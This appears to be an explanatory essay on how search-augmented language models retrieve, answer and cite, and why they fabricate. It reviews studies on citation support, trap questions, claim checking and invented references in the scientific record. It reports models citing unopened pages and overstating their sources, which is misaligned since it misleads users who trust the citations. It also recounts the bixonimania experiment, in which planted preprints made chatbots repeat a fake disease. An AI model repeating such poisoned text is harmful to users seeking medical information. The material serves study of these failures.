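1. **Forming a query.** The model writes a search query, unless it decides that it can answer without one. It may put its guess into the query, and a search for "station closed 1964" will favour pages about the closures of 1964.
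2. **Finding and ranking passages.** Some search engines match words. Others turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank passages by similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This finds passages on the same subject, whether or not they contain the answer. A page about the next town's station can outrank a scanned notice with the right date.
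3. **Placing them before the model.** The system puts the best passages into the prompt, often after cutting them to a fixed length. A cut can separate a date from the name of its station.
4. **Answering.** The passages make some tokens more probable, but the weights still contain the association between small stations and the 1960s. If the passages give only the opening year, the model may supply the closing year from the pattern.
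5. **Citing.** In many systems the model writes the citations too, so it can attach a real link to a sentence that came from somewhere else. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### The same questions with and without search

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions written from BBC News stories, usually within a day of publication. The events came after the models' training data ended. On the North American questions, accuracy was 51–61% without search and 89–97% with it. Picking at random would have scored 20%, so even without search the models could infer or guess a good deal about these events. The answer options also helped, since accuracy on one later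 day's questions fell from 87% to about 70% when the models had to answer in their own words.

The search caused most of the errors. Three language models sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the search had found nothing adequate, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the answer came from English-language shipping pages that gave 10–12%. The answering models misread the correct source in only 3.3% of cases. These shares are rough, because the three judging models agreed unanimously on just over half of the errors, but the gap between search failures and misreadings is large.

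Search helps less when a model has to write at length. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and asked for citations. The figures are the percentage of checked claims that failed, except in programming, where they are the percentage of replies with at least one invented package or function.

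| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

A claim failed if the cited work was wrong or didn't support it. Many failed claims may therefore be true, especially those made without search, when the models had to cite from memory. By contrast, on SimpleQA's short questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues. GPT-5 had scored 49% without search in Kalai and colleagues' test.

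On the research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but its unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The model usually found a real paper but often attributed things to it that it didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.5's unsupported content fell much more, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can still write what such a paper would typically report.

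### When the passages do not contain the answer

The largest test of this problem is Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so a program could score every answer without a human or a model as judge. Some were trap questions about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. The test covered 35 open models and used 172 billion tokens.

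With 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt (roughly 24,000 English words), the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. The median model fabricated about 25%. More text usually made things worse:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
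| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

These percentages cover only questions that the documents don't answer, with each model at the randomness setting that suited it best. If the documents don't answer one in ten of a user's questions, a model that fabricates answers to 25% of those will fabricate answers to 2.5% of all questions. Roig didn't test the leading commercial models, and documents made from templates are tidier than real files.

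A model that can find facts in a document may still fail to notice when they are missing. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly when the answer was there, but fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions. A company that tested this model only on answerable questions would probably judge it reliable and miss the fabrications.

Developers can add a separate check before the model answers. In the one Hailey Joren and colleagues described in *Sufficient Context* (2024), a language model judges whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. The system combines that judgment with the answering model's own confidence to estimate the risk of an error, and abstains if the risk is too high. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%. The gain is modest, and making the system abstain more often would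 also discard more correct answers.

Such a check matters most for things that are real but obscure. In tests without long conversations, Fan and colleagues asked models about made-up artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones. A search for an obscure station will probably return something about the town, even if it doesn't give the closure date.

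No passage can answer a question that rests on a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that altered one detail of a real news story, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". Accuracy for four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% and 70%. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false premise 64% of the time. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, but the five substantive options all described groups of nine, so a model could have rejected them by counting. One of those options matched the article's description of the nine victims. The test used deliberately misleading questions in English over four days, so its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary questions mislead a model.

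### When a passage and the model's memory disagree

A model may also find the right passage but answer from memory or its own reasoning instead. Suzgun and colleagues classified 8.2% of all errors this way, but 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini answered 93.7% of questions correctly, so these errors occurred on about 1.3% of its questions.

Some of these answers are arguably better than the official ones. A BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles. The test marked the usual figure as wrong because it didn't match the article. That is fair if the question is what the article reported, but a user who wants the length of the border is better off with the model's memory.

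When a retrieved page and the model's memory disagree, which to believe depends on how reliable each is. Suppose the page is right 95% of the time on a type of question, the memory is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the page are 0.95 × 0.30 to 0.05 × 0.70, or about 8 to 1. If the page is instead an unknown blog that is right 60% of the time and the memory is right 95% of the time, the odds are nearly 13 to 1 in favour of the memory. A system that always follows the page protects the user from stale or guessed answers but not from bad pages. When the model can't estimate these reliabilities, it is safer to report both answers and their sources.

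### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so researchers check each claim separately. A language model splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. In an answer about a station, for example, the model replaces "It" in "It closed in 1964" with the station's name. A checker then searches for evidence on each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

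Suppose an assistant answers the question about the town's station with four claims, and a checker finds the following:

| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The station opened in 1874 | A county history gives 1874 | Supported |
| The Midland Railway built it | A railway archive names the Great Northern | Contradicted |
| It closed in 1964 | No page gives a date | Not found |
| The building is now a house | A planning record describes the conversion | Supported |

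The answer scores 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the checker leaves out claims it found no evidence on, the score is 2 out of 3, or 67%. An assistant that gave only the first and last claims would score 100% without answering the question, so the score should be paired with a measure of how much the answer covers. An average also can't show that the claim without support was the one about the closure, which the user had asked about. "Not found" doesn't mean false, because the evidence may be offline or on a page the search missed.

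A widely used checker called SAFE makes five searches per claim and reads only the snippets the search engine returns. It can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because of an ambiguous snippet. Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens whole pages and PDFs and keeps searching until it has enough evidence, up to a limit. On just over 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If they were right, the better checker was wrong on about one claim in eight.

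### How often cited pages support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports and compared each cited sentence with its source. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only between 39% and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of the pages it cited were relevant, but they supported just 48% of its claims.

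The method may make the models look worse than they are. If several sentences came before a single citation, it assigned the citation to all of them, though the citation may have applied only to the last. A language model made the judgments and counted "uncertain" as unsupported.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. A report based on more searching may also contain more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a report's long list of sources is weak evidence that its claims are right.

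Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But it points out that such scores assume the cited pages can be opened, and reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. The spread between 39% and 94% probably reflects differences in tasks and scoring as much as differences between models.

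A report's conclusion can also overstate what its sources show together, even if some of them support it. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, they used one agent to collect supporting evidence from the cited documents and another to look for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then rated the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Depending on the set of questions, 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which counts as a material overstatement. The figure was 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. An agent told to look for objections will usually find some, so these percentages may be too high. The differences between systems are better evidence, since every system went through the same procedure.

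None of these tests checks whether the source itself is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage, and the reliability of the source.

### Several models reading one page

Retrieval can make models agree on errors that they wouldn't have made from memory. If two models faithfully repeat the same wrong page, they give the same wrong answer. The more closely models follow a shared source, the more of its errors they all repeat, so their matching answers count as only one piece of evidence.

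Suzgun and colleagues found signs of this in Hindi. All six chatbots did worst on the Hindi questions, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other languages. Chatbots from all four companies repeatedly gave similar wrong answers, apparently because their searches turned up English pages with different details. This is suggestive, but each question had only four wrong options, so some matches were inevitable. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, yet it accounted for only 3.1% of citations.

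The chatbots often used different sites. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts automated access and companies respond to that differently. But different sites don't guarantee separate evidence. If three assistants give the same date, citing an encyclopedia, a local blog and a travel guide, and the blog and the guide both took the date from the encyclopedia, the three answers share one source. Counting independent sources requires tracing each answer to the page it cites, and each page to wherever its author got the information.

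A model may also have written the source, as is likely for the books sold under the name Elias Thorne. Any confabulations in such a text aren't marked as guesses. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated.

### A planted disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and dark or pink eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that nobody has peer-reviewed).

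The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, as the researcher recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

Chatbots from several companies repeated the claim anyway. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some questions named the disease, but others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. A model couldn't infer the name from those details, so the answers that supplied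 it must have come from the planted text.

Osmanovic Thunström meant to show how false text gets into training data, but the earliest answers probably came from search. The first blog post dates from March 2024, and Copilot, which Microsoft had built into its search engine Bing, was repeating the claim in April, sooner than developers can usually train and release a model. The case also doesn't show how often chatbots repeat such claims. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbots ruled out ordinary conditions such as allergies before suggesting bixonimania.

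In November 2024 bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted the article in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, including the one to the fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the retraction, and the notice does not explain how the reference got there.

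For those sixteen months, a claim-by-claim checker that searched for the link between bixonimania and blue light could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. It would probably have marked the claim as supported by five documents, all of which came from one person's invention. The documents would also have passed a test for sufficient context, since they answered the question. Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as more real, though she gives no before-and-after figures.

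False text about a new or obscure subject is especially effective because there are no accurate pages to compete with it. A planted page about diabetes would have to outrank thousands of good ones, but no page explained that bixonimania didn't exist until the press covered the experiment. After that, several chatbots corrected their answers.

### Invented references that enter the record

False sources enter the scientific record by accident when researchers copy invented references from chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles could not be found even before chatbots became common, mostly because of formatting errors or gaps in databases, so they measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above that earlier level. They estimate that the four collections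 they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Peer review removed few invented references. When biology preprints containing them were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references remained. A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025.

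Invented references are still a small minority. By August 2025 they made up 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of Zhao and colleagues' collections and 1.9% in the fourth, which holds preprints in social science and law. Automatic searches can exaggerate the problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education by hand and found that 30 were invented, but most were ordinary errors or valid variants. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in four AI survey papers and none in 46 others. Only about 2% of the references in the two worst papers were fabricated, so a reader who spot-checked ten would probably miss them, though both papers also had many other problems.

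*GhostCite* (2026) warns that future models trained on these papers may reproduce the invented references. Search can spread the references even before those models are trained. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear as references in other papers. A person or model that looks up one of these titles will find an entry for it and papers that cite it.

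This could make agreement between models weaker evidence that a reference is real. In Naser's test, a title that several models gave was usually real, but models that search the same index can all find the same invented title.

Researchers' own checks have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar had a matching record or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title. Relying on citations is reasonable for old books and obscure reports that no database lists, but it also lets an invented reference pass once enough authors have copied it, unless someone tries to open the work itself.
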